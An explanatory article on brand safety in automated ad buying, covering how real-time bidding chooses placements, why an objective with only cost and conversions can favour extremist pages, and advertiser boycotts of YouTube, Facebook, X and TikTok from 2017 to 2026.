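# Brand safety crises in automated advertising, from the 2017 YouTube boycott onward

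## How automated buying decides where an ad appears

Brand safety means keeping ads away from content that almost no advertiser would accept, such as terrorist propaganda or the sexual exploitation of children. It became a major concern for the advertising industry in 2017, when hundreds of companies stopped buying ads on YouTube after learning that their ads had run on extremist videos. The companies had given software their goals, target audience and budget, and the software had chosen the videos.

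Automated buying, which the industry calls programmatic buying, means buying ad space through software, usually through a separate auction for each ad view. An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. Advertisers usually calculate the price per thousand impressions, called the CPM (cost per mille). An ad's placement is the page, video, app or feed position where it appears.

### From contracts to auctions

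Web publishers at first sold their space much as newspapers did. *Appendix M* of the 2020 digital advertising study by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives the history. A publisher and an advertiser signed a contract for a set number of impressions over a set period at a fixed price. But publishers could not know in advance how many visitors their sites would have, so they had space left over that no contract covered. Ad networks bought this space from many sites, repackaged it and sold it on, so an advertiser who bought from a network was already buying a bundle of sites.

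Next came ad exchanges, marketplaces that auction each impression at the moment a visitor generates it. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) dates the first ones to around 2005. Exchanges were appealing because an impression's value depends on who sees it. A shoe company will pay more to reach someone who has been shopping for shoes, and an auction lets it raise its bid for that person alone. In its later competition case against Google, the CMA found that most display advertising (banners, videos and the like) is sold through automated systems rather than direct deals.

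### One ad view, from page load to payment

When someone opens an article on a news site, the page loads with an empty ad space, and a request to fill it goes to a supply-side platform, a company that sells ad space for publishers. Most of these platforms now run auctions themselves, having largely merged with the exchanges that used to run them, so this section calls both "exchanges." Since about 2015, many publishers have offered the same impression to several exchanges at once.

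The exchange sends information about the visitor and the page, in a message called a bid request, to a number of demand-side platforms, which are the software buyers use. Each platform holds many advertisers' campaigns, works out which fit the visitor, and puts a price on showing each ad. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (2022) says the platform estimates potential revenue and possible cost, and a bidding function turns these estimates into a bid. This must happen quickly because slow pages annoy visitors. *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) gives 100 milliseconds as an example of the usual limit.

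The exchange ranks the bids by price and by any priorities the publisher has set, then passes the winner to the publisher's ad server. The ad server makes the final choice because the publisher may also have promised space to advertisers under direct deals. The chosen ad then loads in its slot on the page.

The price the winner pays depends on the type of auction. Real-time bidding typically began with second-price auctions, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. In theory, an advertiser in such an auction does best by bidding exactly what the impression is worth to it. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid.

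Winning an auction and paying for the ad are separate events in the *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5*, a message standard that the industry consortium IAB Tech Lab published in 2016, shortly before the YouTube boycott. The bidder feeds the win notice into its pricing algorithm, and charges the budget when it receives a billing notice, which the exchange may delay until the ad has reached the device or become viewable. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq explain in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) that the money then goes to the account whose seller ID was in the bid request, and that low-quality sites sometimes sell under the ID of a more reputable site.

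At no point in this sequence does anyone working for the advertiser look at the page.

### What the bid request carries

The buyer's software therefore gets most of its information from the bid request. In *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) list what a request can contain. It can include identifiers that link the person viewing the page to her earlier browsing, as well as her year of birth, gender, interests, and location down to latitude and longitude. It can also include the maker, model and operating system of her device, and the page's address and category or topic.

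Buyers then add to the personal information about the visitor. Data management platforms, another kind of intermediary, try to match her to records from the advertiser or from data brokers. Competition encourages this because a bidder with more specific information about her can target her more precisely and outbid the others.

A bid request could contain little information about the page where the ad would appear. Under OpenRTB 2.5, a seller had to supply little more than an ID for the request and a description of at least one impression. IAB Tech Lab described a site ID or page address as useful but "not strictly required." A publisher could ask for an alias in place of the site's name, and a blank field normally meant "unknown." When a video player was embedded in another publisher's page, even the exchange might not know where the video was running.

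The standard did have block lists, but these let sellers reject particular advertisers or product categories. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand safety*, points out that even the 2022 version has no standard field for a page's safety score. Even a complete request includes the page's address and some labels, but not the article itself. A bidder that cares about the content needs someone to have classified the page beforehand, or has to check it after winning.

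### How YouTube differs

On YouTube, Google fills nearly every role in the sequence, since it owns the site, runs the auction and supplies the buying tools. Outside platforms could once buy ads there too, but Google announced in 2015 that it would cut them off, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. By the time of the CMA's study, advertisers could buy YouTube ads only through Google's own tools, Google Ads and Display & Video 360. In 2022 Reuters reported that Google had offered to let rival intermediaries place ads on YouTube to try to settle an EU antitrust investigation.

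Large advertisers had strong reasons to accept these terms. In *Appendix ZA* of its study, the CMA put YouTube's monthly reach at over 90% of people online in the UK. It estimated that YouTube's video advertising was worth 80 to 110% as much as all video advertising on the UK's open market, which consists of the websites and apps that sell through exchanges.

Google told the CMA that it did not sell skippable video ads, by then its main YouTube format, through real-time bidding. Its auction system considered the advertiser's bid and campaign goals, the types of ads the viewer had recently seen and how likely the viewer was to watch to the end. Advertisers may pay per view instead of per impression. Google's *About YouTube's cost-per-view (CPV) bidding* explains that a higher bid improves an ad's chances of appearing, and that Google tries to charge only what is necessary for the ad to appear.

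According to *Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, Smothers and colleagues, 2022), a study of the ads on conspiracy videos, the advertiser uploads the ad, sets the targeting and chooses a bid, and Google determines where and when the ad runs. Advertisers can restrict a campaign to particular channels, videos or topics, but they have to do this themselves, and it is laborious. On the open web, a buyer can include or exclude a whole site. YouTube is a single site full of other people's uploads, so buyers there have to include or exclude individual channels or videos.

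Buying has also been moving away from the open web. In 2026, a US court ordered changes to Google's advertising business. According to Digiday's *Google’s ad tech remedies arrive just as the platform battle moves*, the ruling lets Google keep its exchange and publisher ad server, and mainly concerns open-web display ads. Those ads fell from more than 40% of impressions bought through Google's AdWords in 2019 to 11% in 2025.

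### Choosing a publication, choosing an audience

A maker of running shoes can buy space in a running magazine, expecting runners to read it. Advertisers call this contextual buying. The company can also pay to reach people whose browsing suggests that they run, wherever they are online. Advertisers call this audience buying.

When a shoe company buys an ad in a running magazine, it chooses the readers and the surrounding content together, and someone at the company has probably looked through a copy. Audience buying lets the company choose the readers without choosing the content. When the auction takes place, a runner may be reading race results or visiting a site about secret world governments, and she fits the target audience in both cases because her interest in shoes is the same.

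Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that a seller could auction ad space based on the page's content, the country and the time of day, without using personal data. In practice, bidders also evaluate the person, and this is so common that real-time bidding is also called "audience buying". Google's system allows targeting by both content and audience. Ballard and colleagues add that ad delivery systems usually optimize further within the advertiser's limits, favoring the people and slots that seem most likely to produce an interaction. An advertiser who specifies only an audience therefore lets the system choose what content the ad appears beside.

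Goal-level control here means setting an automated buyer's objective, audience and budget while software chooses each placement. It appeals to advertisers because ads can appear on hundreds of millions of websites, far more than any staff could inspect, and because they can measure results in sales. The difficulty is that advertisers also care about things the objective, audience and budget don't cover.

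### The buyer's problem as a formula

A simplified version of the software's task makes the difficulty plain. Suppose the objective is conversions, meaning purchases, sign-ups or whatever other action the advertiser wants. The software then has to solve this problem:

**maximize Σ rᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ qᵢ, for placements i in P**

Here xᵢ is the number of impressions, in thousands, that the software buys on placement i, and qᵢ is the number available there. For each thousand impressions on that placement, rᵢ is the number of conversions the software expects and cᵢ is the price, or CPM. B is the budget. P is the set of permitted placements, which includes everything for sale unless someone has narrowed it.

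The solution is to compute the cost of a conversion on each placement, cᵢ/rᵢ, and buy from the cheapest upward until the budget is spent. The formula has no term for the subject of a page or video. Content can affect the choice by changing the predicted response rᵢ, as when people reading about marathons buy more running shoes, or by removing a placement from P. It might also affect the price. If cautious advertisers avoid a page, fewer bidders compete for it and the price may fall, which would make the page a better buy for everyone who has not excluded it.

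In an invented example, a newspaper page costs $8 per thousand impressions and an extremist page costs $2. Both produce 0.5 conversions per thousand impressions, so a conversion costs $16 on the newspaper page ($8 ÷ 0.5) and $4 on the extremist page ($2 ÷ 0.5). A budget of $1,000 buys 62.5 conversions on the newspaper page or 250 on the extremist page. If the extremist page has enough impressions to sell, the software spends the whole budget there.

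In a live auction, the software reaches this result through its bids. If it will pay at most $10 for a conversion and expects 0.5 conversions per thousand impressions on either page, it bids $5 per thousand. That bid wins the extremist page at $2 and loses the newspaper page at $8, which is the correct outcome by the measure the advertiser supplied.

Suppose the advertiser also counts harm to its reputation, and that a conversion is worth $20 to the company, each impression on the extremist page does a fixed amount of harm, and impressions on the newspaper page do none.

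| What $1,000 buys | Newspaper page, CPM $8 | Extremist page, CPM $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 125,000 | 500,000 |
| Conversions | 62.5 | 250 |
| Value of conversions at $20 each | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Value after harm of half a cent per impression | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Value after harm of one cent per impression | $1,250 | $0 |

At a reputational cost of half a cent per impression, the extremist page is still the better buy. At three quarters of a cent, the harm comes to $3,750 and both placements are worth $1,250. Above that, the other placement is better. Adding a reputational cost to the objective therefore keeps the ad off the extremist page only if the cost is large enough. The advertiser has no obvious way to estimate this cost, since no sales report contains it. It also probably varies, because half a million impressions may go unnoticed until a journalist takes a screenshot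 of one.

With an exclusion, the advertiser doesn't need the estimate. The advertiser removes the extremist page from P, and the software buys the newspaper page however large the discount elsewhere. The campaign gets 187.5 fewer conversions, which looks like a pure loss in the campaign report because the report doesn't count avoided scandals. An exclusion also works only if the software can recognize the page, which blank or aliased fields in the bid request can prevent.

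*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the general problem as unspecified side effects. If a system's objective covers only one quantity, it gives no weight to other things the system's choices may damage.

Ad space beside harmful content is not always cheaper, as it is in the example. Much of an impression's price depends on the visitor, and a visitor whom advertisers want is still valuable to them on a page with harmful content. Vekaria and colleagues also describe how sellers who misrepresent where their space is can attract premium bids for slots on a low-quality site. Even without a lower price, the extremist page could win. If it cost the same $8 per thousand impressions as the newspaper but brought 0.6 conversions instead of 0.5, each conversion would cost $13.33 instead of $16, and the software would still choose it. Being willing to pay more therefore does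 not protect an advertiser from these placements.

### Brand safety and brand suitability

Someone has to decide what to exclude from P, and some of those decisions are much easier than others. Hardly any company wants to appear beside a beheading video, but companies differ on war reports and comedians who swear. The industry uses the term "brand safety" for excluding content that almost no advertiser would accept, and "brand suitability" for one advertiser's own limits on lawful but sensitive content. In an example of brand suitability from *Explaining brand suitability* (Rijo, 2026), a video game publisher may accept a page that a toy maker turns down.

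The limits can be fine. In one of Rijo's examples, an airline accepts feature journalism about aviation safety but refuses live footage of a crash, though both might attract the same travelers. The airline is concerned with adjacency, the appearance of its ad on, before, after or beside a particular piece of content. A rule against the whole subject of air accidents would exclude both the feature and the footage.

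In the formula, brand safety removes the same placements from every advertiser's P, while brand suitability gives each advertiser its own P. A platform can handle brand safety for all its customers with one list of forbidden content. It cannot do the same for suitability, because a single list would either exclude a lot of acceptable space or allow placements that some companies would regret. The platform also cannot tell from a budget and a sales target whether the buyer is the toy maker or the game publisher, so each advertiser has to state its own limits. Someone then has to classify the world's pages and videos finely enough for those limits to apply.

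## The 2017 YouTube boycott

The boycott began with an investigation by the London newspaper The Times (2017), which reported on February 9 that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos and websites. An ad for the new Mercedes E-Class started a few seconds into a YouTube video called *Beautiful Nasheed*, which showed the flag of the jihadist group Isis while a song praised jihad. The video had more than 115,000 views, according to *Car companies among brands funding terror through online adverts* (2017), a version of the story for motorists. Marie Curie, a hospice charity, had an ad on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group. An ad from the retailer Argos ran on a sexually explicit video. The problem extended to the open web, where the supermarket Waitrose and the Victoria and Albert Museum were advertising on the website of Britain First, a far-right party.

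The Times explained that the buying software tracks people from site to site, so someone who visits the Mercedes website in February may see a Mercedes ad in April on whatever page she has open. A reporter who has been looking at car websites may likewise see car ads on extremist videos, so the brands in the article could partly reflect the reporters' own browsing. The findings don't show how often the videos' usual viewers saw the same ads.

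To earn money from a video, an uploader first had to join AdSense, Google's program for paying publishers. Approval took from a few days to a few weeks. The uploader then received 55% of the ad revenue and Google kept 45%. Supporters of extremist groups were apparently among those approved. In some cases the money went to whoever owned the music in the video. For example, the owner of a song by the group Final War that opens with a dream of a white nation collected the payment for ads from Argos and Marie Curie on one Combat 18 video.

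How much the uploaders earned is unclear. In March The Times put the usual rate at $7.60 per thousand ad views, but City A.M.'s *Government pulls YouTube ads after investigation into taxpayers funding extremism* noted that the newspaper gave no total. In a blog post disputing the rate, the ad technology vendor cool.co traced it to a 2014 article about what advertisers paid through one buyer. The vendor said that the video's owner in that article kept about $0.84 per thousand views, after intermediaries took their margins and views without ads were counted. At $7.60, 115,000 ad views would earn a video's maker $874, but the same number of views would earn $97 at $0.84.

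The first withdrawals were modest. Jaguar Land Rover, whose ads had run on the same pro-Isis video, stopped all its UK digital advertising the day after the story, according to Marketing Week's *Should brands be pulling digital ad spend over ‘funding terror’ claims?* (2017). Marie Curie and the holiday company Sandals also cut back. Mercedes asked its media agencies, which buy ad space for advertisers, to review the lists of website terms they used to block unsuitable placements.

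### From London to the United States

In mid-March Google was already in trouble with the British parliament. Peter Barron, a Google vice president, told MPs that the company did not look for hate content on YouTube and relied on users to report it (9to5Google, 2017). *UK Government pulls all its ads from YouTube* (Chapman, 2017) reports that a Google vice president also told them that a video by David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, did not breach its guidelines. Advertisers mostly cared about whether YouTube should sell ads on such a video, which is a separate question from whether it should host the video.

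The Guardian withdrew all its advertising from Google on Thursday, March 16, after its ads appeared on extremist videos. On Friday The Times published a second investigation, quoted in Stratechery's *Ad Agencies and Accountability*. It found ads for the BBC, the British navy and air force, the Home Office and London's transport authority on videos by Duke, the radio host Michael Savage and Steven Anderson, an American pastor who had praised the killing of 49 people in a gay nightclub. Taxpayers were therefore helping to pay Anderson, whom Britain had barred from the country. The Cabinet Office suspended government advertising on YouTube and summoned Google to explain how it would keep government ads away from such material. The government was spending £60 million a year on digital advertising of all kinds, according to The Irish Times' *Havas withdraws ad spending from Google and YouTube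 in UK*.

Havas UK, the British arm of a French advertising group, paused its clients' ads on YouTube and on Google's network of other websites the same day. The Algemeiner (2017), citing The Times, reported that Havas UK had 240 British clients and spent about £175 million a year on digital advertising for them, including about £35 million with Google. The pause did not spread through the industry. *Havas freezes entire Google and YouTube ad spend in the UK* (Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2017) reports that Havas's parent company called the pause temporary and said it would not do the same in other countries, and that the group's chief executive said he had not known about it. Other agency networks told Hickman (2017), in *Media agencies to avoid Google ban*, that they had no plans for blanket bans.

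Matt Brittin, Google's head in Europe, apologized at an advertising conference in London on Monday, March 20. Mostrous (2017) reported in the Times article *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content* that more than 250 companies had suspended advertising with Google. They included Marks & Spencer, Lloyds Bank, McDonald's and L'Oréal, and Volkswagen, Toyota and Tesco had just joined them. The agency Havas alone had 240 clients in Britain, so if The Times included them all, Havas's decision accounted for most of the total, and many of those clients may have made no decision of their own.

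Brittin said that Google reviewed 98% of flagged videos within 24 hours. The Times had flagged six antisemitic videos the week before, and Google removed none of them within 24 hours. It took down four after the newspaper contacted it again. Brittin also said that Google had no plans to employ people to search for extremist content. A day later Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, promised new safeguards and "significant numbers" of extra staff to review videos.

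Despite the promises, the boycott spread to the United States, where the telecoms companies AT&T and Verizon joined on March 22. The Associated Press's *Google's YouTube losing major advertisers upset with videos* (2017) reported that AT&T was stopping all its advertising with Google except search ads, which also meant removing its ads from more than two million other websites. Johnson & Johnson and PepsiCo had also joined by March 27, according to Ingram's *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* (2017). In Australia, the federal government, the telecoms company Telstra and dozens of others suspended their ads.

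### How the Guardian's ad reached the videos

The Guardian's ads invited people to become paying members of the newspaper. *Government and Guardian take action against Google and YouTube* (Glenday, 2017) reports that an agency bought the space for the newspaper, apparently through AdX, Google's ad exchange. Google had said in 2015 that it would close YouTube to outside buying software, so the agency probably used one of Google's own tools.

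The ads appeared alongside very different kinds of videos. In *Government and Guardian suspend Youtube ads after Times revelations over extremist material*, Ponsford mentions a Britain First video. Fortune (2017) lists videos of American white nationalists, a hate preacher banned from Britain and a controversial Islamist preacher. Nobody choosing videos to carry a left-of-center newspaper's ads would have selected this combination.

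The agency's instructions are not public, but cool.co made a plausible guess that the campaign used retargeting, which shows ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's website. A Times reporter who also read the Guardian would then have seen the membership ad on every extremist video she opened. That would explain the odd mix of videos, which had only the viewer in common. But a campaign aimed at a broad audience across all of YouTube could have produced the same mix, and cool.co conceded that only the account settings would show which method was used.

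If the software correctly identifies a viewer as a regular reader of a publication, it has targeted the publication's membership ad well, because she is a good prospect even while watching a white nationalist's video.

Probably no one could have objected to the placements beforehand. The software picked each video after a viewer had opened it, so the Guardian and its agency could not review a schedule of placements in advance, as they could for television. Someone at Google may have looked at the channels earlier, because cool.co said that a team there checked new accounts by hand as well as automatically. But that check only determined whether a channel could carry ads, and it may have happened long before the Guardian's campaign existed and before the channel uploaded the video. The agency also could not hire an outside company to check the videos, because Google did not allow it. Digiday's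 *The YouTube ad boycott concisely explained* identifies this refusal as the central issue in the affair.

### Why the existing controls failed

In early 2017, advertisers on YouTube already had some control over where their ads appeared. In a March 17 statement, *Improving our brand safety controls*, Ronan Harris, who ran Google's British business, listed tools that included settings to exclude topics or whole categories of site (Harris, 2017). Google's policies also prohibited ads on hate speech and on gory or offensive content, and Harris wrote that the company had kept ads off more than 300 million YouTube videos in 2016.

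All of this depended on a person or program having identified what a video contained. L'Oréal said it managed its ad buying tightly and Google had sold it ad space on wrongly categorized videos. Channel 4, the British broadcaster, said YouTube had given its agency assurances about placements and then broken them. *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads* (Degun, 2017) quotes both companies and ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, which objected that YouTube placed ads on new uploads before anyone had classified them.

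Relying on users to report videos was a weak safeguard because the people most likely to watch an extremist channel are its supporters, who have little reason to report it.

Google defended itself by pointing out that users were uploading 400 hours of video every minute. Stratechery calculated that watching a week's uploads would take more than 100,000 people working full time. Software could process that much video but had trouble interpreting it. In an interview summarized by WARC, Schindler said that blocking every video containing a particular racial slur would remove a large share of rap music and many black activist groups along with the racists.

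Stratechery put much of the blame on the agencies. Watching all of YouTube may be impossible, but checking where one client's ads have run is a much smaller job, and The Times had done it. Dyana Najdi, a YouTube executive, faulted the advertisers themselves, telling The Drum (2017) that brands "weren't as involved as they should have been with agencies on suitability." The criticism has some force. Bloomberg's *YouTube's Better-Than-TV Pitch Undermined by Offensive Video* (2017) noted that advertisers often bought across the whole site or large groups of popular channels. A company that buys this way gives up nearly every choice about content. The agencies also had a reason to go along with it. ISBA told The Times it suspected automated buying was growing because agencies profited from it, and some agencies were accused of adding mark-ups that clients couldn't see. The largest agencies denied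 wrongdoing.

Still, neglect doesn't explain what happened to Channel 4, which had obtained assurances, or to L'Oréal, if its account is right. Both did roughly what Najdi recommended, and their ads still ran on the same videos as everyone else's, though both companies had an interest in blaming Google.

### Google's estimate of the problem

In early April, Google's Schindler responded that the videos the company's top advertisers had flagged received "less than 1/1000th of a percent of the advertisers' total impressions," according to Mumbrella's *Google surrenders with third party verification for advertisers on YouTube*.

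A thousandth of a percent is one in 100,000, so a campaign of 100 million impressions would have had fewer than 1,000 on the flagged videos. At a CPM of $8, the whole campaign would have cost $800,000, and the impressions on flagged videos less than $8.

The claim covers only videos that advertisers had flagged. The brands told The Times they had "no idea" where their ads were running, so they could flag only what they or somebody else had happened to find. Nobody outside Google could check the figure or estimate what it left out. Schindler described the problem to Recode both as "tiny, tiny" and as one that Google had had "at scale, for a long time." Both could be true, since a very small share of YouTube's ads may still be a great many ads.

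The advertisers were reacting to screenshots in a national newspaper. A screenshot needs only one impression, so the share, even if it was right, did not measure what they were afraid of. Campaign reports gave no warning because a buyer who looks only at averages would ignore a placement that took $8 out of $800,000.

### What the boycott cost Google

Digiday's *Big brand pullouts will have had limited impact on YouTube* reported differing forecasts of the boycott's cost to Google. Nomura Instinet estimated that it could reach $750 million, and Brian Wieser of Pivotal Research suggested about $1 billion in annual revenue, though he admitted it was "all guess work." RBC Capital Markets left its forecast unchanged. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $14 billion in market value between March 17 and March 29, according to Forrester's *YouTube Concerns Will Boost The Long-Run Outlook For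 Online Video Ad Spend* (2017).

Alphabet then published its first-quarter results. Revenue had risen 22% to $24.8 billion and profit 29% to $5.4 billion, and the shares climbed nearly 5% in late trading, as Liedtke reported for the Associated Press.

These results can't show much about whether the boycott worked, though they are often taken to show that it failed. The withdrawals began in the last two weeks of the quarter, and Alphabet did not publish YouTube's revenue separately. The research firm eMarketer had expected YouTube to bring in about $7 billion in 2017, so the $750 million loss Nomura estimated would have been more than a tenth of YouTube's revenue. Spread over a year, it would have been about $188 million a quarter, or less than 1% of Alphabet's revenue.

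Better evidence from ad-tracking firms mostly points to a small effect. Pathmatics, one such firm, found that total US spending on YouTube was fairly stable through March 30. Spending by the top 200 advertisers fell during March but stayed above its January level, and it normally rises and falls with film and television launches. Pathmatics could not track ads in mobile apps well, so its trends are more reliable than its totals. By May, spending was higher than a year earlier.

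When large brands left YouTube's ad auction, other advertisers apparently took their place. A media buyer at the Boston agency CTP told Digiday that her bids initially won about 8% more impressions at the same price, but that the advantage disappeared after about three weeks. She suspected that prices had moved by only a few pennies. According to Reuters' *YouTube's bid to grab TV dollars imperiled by advertiser revolt* (2017), YouTube had many small customers who could not afford television campaigns. Few of them had to worry about a newspaper reporting on where their ads appeared.

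In *Did angry advertisers really boycott YouTube?*, Todd Krizelman (2017), who ran the ad-tracking company MediaRadar, found that among the American brands, Starbucks, Pepsi and the satellite broadcaster Dish abruptly stopped buying ads in April, while General Motors and Walmart kept advertising. Johnson & Johnson paused in late March and resumed in April.

By June most US advertisers were returning, agency executives told Digiday. Most American clients of GroupM, the ad-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, had come back "to some degree," some with small budgets. The boycott had no announced end. MarketWatch said only that it "appears to be over," in an October 2018 headline that Manafy later added to *A timeline of the YouTube brand safety debacle* (2017).

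### Was it a bargaining move?

Many ad buyers doubted the outrage was sincere. They had known for years that cheap ads on YouTube might run next to offensive videos, and Digiday had reported on a similar case in 2011, when ads for Microsoft's MSN ran next to an animation of a man beating up his girlfriend. One anonymous buyer predicted in Digiday's *‘They get a lot of PR value’* that Verizon and AT&T would enjoy the good publicity and "probably go back in a few weeks."

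Several of the most vocal critics also had something to gain. AT&T and Verizon were trying to sell more digital ads. News Corp, which owns The Times, launched a competing ad network at about the same time. Television companies were about to begin their annual spring sales to advertisers, and worried YouTube customers were likely buyers. Stratechery argued that Havas had revealed how little power it had over Google by limiting its pause to Britain and calling it temporary. It said an agency with real power would have pulled out everywhere until Google changed.

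Some of the demands support the view that the boycott was mainly a bargaining move. Within days, advertisers asked for discounts, which do nothing to keep an ad off a neo-Nazi video and make sense only as compensation or leverage. Agencies also wanted better data on how many times each person had seen an ad, a request unrelated to extremism.

The first demands were about ad placement rather than price. The Guardian wanted guarantees that the misplacement would not happen again. Havas wanted assurance that Google would classify videos quickly enough and filter them correctly. ISBA asked Google to stop selling any ad space it could not guarantee as safe, including space on unclassified uploads. That would have reduced the supply of YouTube ads and probably raised their price, so advertisers seeking a cheaper deal would have been unlikely to request it.

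The demand for outside measurement is consistent with both accounts. Agencies had wanted it long before the boycott, and one executive called the scandal "the final push." But a buyer who sincerely wanted to know where its ads were running would also have asked for it.

How companies spent their money suggests that at least some of the concern was genuine. General Motors moved its ads to the YouTube homepage, where no video plays before or after them. Krizelman also found more national brands on YouTube's selection of top channels. These companies stayed with Google but changed where their ads ran, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they only wanted a discount. But Google's salespeople may have steered them there, as Krizelman believed. His company sold data on advertising, and he admitted to enjoying Google's discomfort, but his findings are evidence against a mass walkout, so bias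 against Google seems unlikely to explain them.

Brands probably had mixed motives, often within the same company. Opportunism can explain why they protested so loudly in March 2017 about something the advertising industry had known since 2011, but the placements were real, and Google never claimed otherwise.

Some ad buyers blamed their own side. Rob Griffin of the agency Almighty told Digiday that "years of the industry chasing the cheapest CPMs" had caused the problem. Paul Mead of the agency VCCP said agencies should be clearer that more control over context means a higher price. Concern about price also brought advertisers back. Joe Barone of GroupM said that clients who suspended their YouTube ads were almost always worried about paying more for each sale or sign-up elsewhere. The head buyer at one large advertiser that was still off YouTube after three months expected the alternatives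 to be slower and less efficient, but was prepared to use them.

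## Later advertiser withdrawals, 2017 to 2026

Ad-buying software adjusts its purchases using the data it gets back, mostly clicks, sales and prices. This data doesn't show whether a placement was offensive, because an impression on an extremist video looks like any other in a campaign report. In 2017, Google's customers learned about offensive placements from a newspaper, and many of them stopped buying ads.

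An advertiser withdrawal is a crude feedback signal. Someone has to look for the ads, which have already run by the time they are reported, and the advertiser usually leaves the whole platform over a handful of placements. The reason for leaving can also be ambiguous, since some companies leave because their ads ran beside something terrible, while others object to what the platform lets people publish, regardless of where their own ads ran. Better placement controls may bring back companies worried about their own ads, but they do little for those that object to the platform's rules.

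### YouTube videos of children, 2017 and 2019

On November 24, 2017, The Times reported that ads for large brands were running on YouTube videos of children where adults had left sexual comments. Mars, Mondelez, Lidl, Diageo and HP stopped advertising on YouTube. HP said it already had strict brand safety controls, and that Google had blamed a misclassified video. Mars and Diageo said they would not resume advertising until suitable safeguards were in place.

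Some of YouTube's volunteer moderators had known about the comments for much longer. They told the BBC that part of the system for reporting such comments had not worked properly for more than a year.

Similar comments caused the next withdrawal. On February 17, 2019, the video blogger Matt Watson showed that YouTube's recommendations could lead a viewer from one ordinary video of a child to many more, which had predatory comments underneath and sometimes carried ads. Nestlé, Disney and the game maker Epic Games paused their YouTube ads within three days, and AT&T and the toy company Hasbro soon followed. AT&T had returned to YouTube only the month before, nearly two years after the first boycott.

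Checking the videos alone would not have prevented these placements. Many of the videos were harmless in themselves, and a review on the day of upload would have missed any comments posted later.

YouTube told Bloomberg that advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos in question over the previous 60 days, and that it would refund them. That is about one dollar in every 230,000 of YouTube's ad revenue, at its average rate for 2018. Like Google's estimate in 2017, the figure covers only videos that somebody had pointed out. Before the end of the month, YouTube turned off comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors. The danger to children, the publicity and the loss of customers like Disney were all better reasons to do this than the $8,000.

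### The Facebook boycott of July 2020

In June 2020 several American advocacy groups, including the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) and the NAACP, asked companies to stop buying ads on Facebook and Instagram in July. They called the campaign Stop Hate for Profit. They thought Facebook was doing too little about hate speech, and it had recently refused to remove a post by President Trump that said "when the looting starts, the shooting starts." The outdoor brands The North Face and REI joined within two days. Verizon, Unilever and Coca-Cola joined the following week, and more than 1,000 companies eventually took part.

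Misplaced ads had a small role in the campaign. The ADL published a letter about a Verizon ad that had appeared beside a QAnon conspiracy video, and Verizon paused its ads the same day. The campaign also asked Facebook to refund advertisers whose ads had run beside posts it later removed. But most of its demands were about the posts themselves and how Facebook handled them, so moving ads away from hateful posts would not have met them.

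The organizers had asked for a one-month boycott, so companies could return in August regardless of how Facebook responded. The organizers remained dissatisfied after meeting its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on July 7, and complained that he had offered no dates or detailed plans. Unilever kept its ads off Facebook in the United States for the rest of the year.

In June, Facebook announced labels for posts like Trump's, and in October it banned Holocaust denial. Some news outlets linked the ban to pressure from the campaign and others. It is hard to say how much the loss of ads contributed to these changes, since the same groups were also lobbying Facebook directly.

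### The departures from Twitter and X

In September 2022, Reuters reported that ads for more than 30 organizations had appeared on the Twitter profile pages of accounts trading in child abuse material. Dyson and Mazda were among the companies that suspended their campaigns in response.

Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, promising looser rules on speech. General Motors paused its ads the next day, and Audi, Pfizer and General Mills soon did the same. These companies were mostly worried about what Musk would allow, and acted before finding their ads beside it. By late November, half of Twitter's top 100 advertisers had left or apparently stopped buying ads, according to a count by Media Matters for America, a liberal group that monitors conservative media.

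More advertisers left a year later, after Musk had renamed the platform X. On November 15, 2023, he endorsed a post accusing Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. The next day Media Matters published screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM, Oracle and two Comcast brands beside posts praising Hitler and the Nazis. IBM suspended its advertising that day, and Apple, Disney, Comcast, Warner Bros. Discovery and Lionsgate followed.

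The two events came a day apart, so the companies' own explanations are the best guide to which one led each of them to withdraw. IBM announced its decision in response to the ad placements. Lionsgate blamed Musk's post, and Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, later said Disney did not want to be associated with the position Musk had taken. Better filtering of ad placements might have kept IBM as an advertiser but could not have resolved Disney's objection to Musk's position.

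X sued Media Matters on November 20, alleging that the group had manufactured the pairings of ads and posts in its screenshots. According to the complaint, Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old to get around a filter on ads for new users, and the account followed only 30 others, all belonging to extremists or large brands. The group then allegedly scrolled and refreshed the feed until it had seen 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user. X said that only Media Matters had seen the IBM, Comcast and Oracle ads beside the posts in question, and that only one other user had seen the Apple ad in that position.

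X did not dispute that the ads had appeared where the screenshots showed them. Media Matters stood by its reporting and called the suit an attempt to silence critics. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case. X also sued some of its former advertisers that month, accusing them of an illegal boycott.

### TikTok in Spain, November 2026

The latest case began when Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organization, spent 35 days looking for child sexual abuse material on TikTok. *Child Safety Enters Election Debate in Spain as TikTok Faces Scrutiny* (Bellio, 2026) reports that Maldita.es counted 1,183 videos and images, with a combined total of more than 48 million views, and 26,000 accounts belonging to potential predators. Maldita.es had first given TikTok a list of about 1,300 such accounts in May.

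Maldita.es had published its main findings by November 9, and it released a separate article about advertising on November 13. The article, *Cuidado con dónde te anuncias en TikTok* (2026), describes about two hours of scrolling through TikTok's main feed on the morning of November 5, during which reporters recorded 21 ads from well-known brands immediately before or after the material they were looking for. Ads for Adobe, Samsung, Starbucks and Colgate appeared within the first 20 minutes of the published log.

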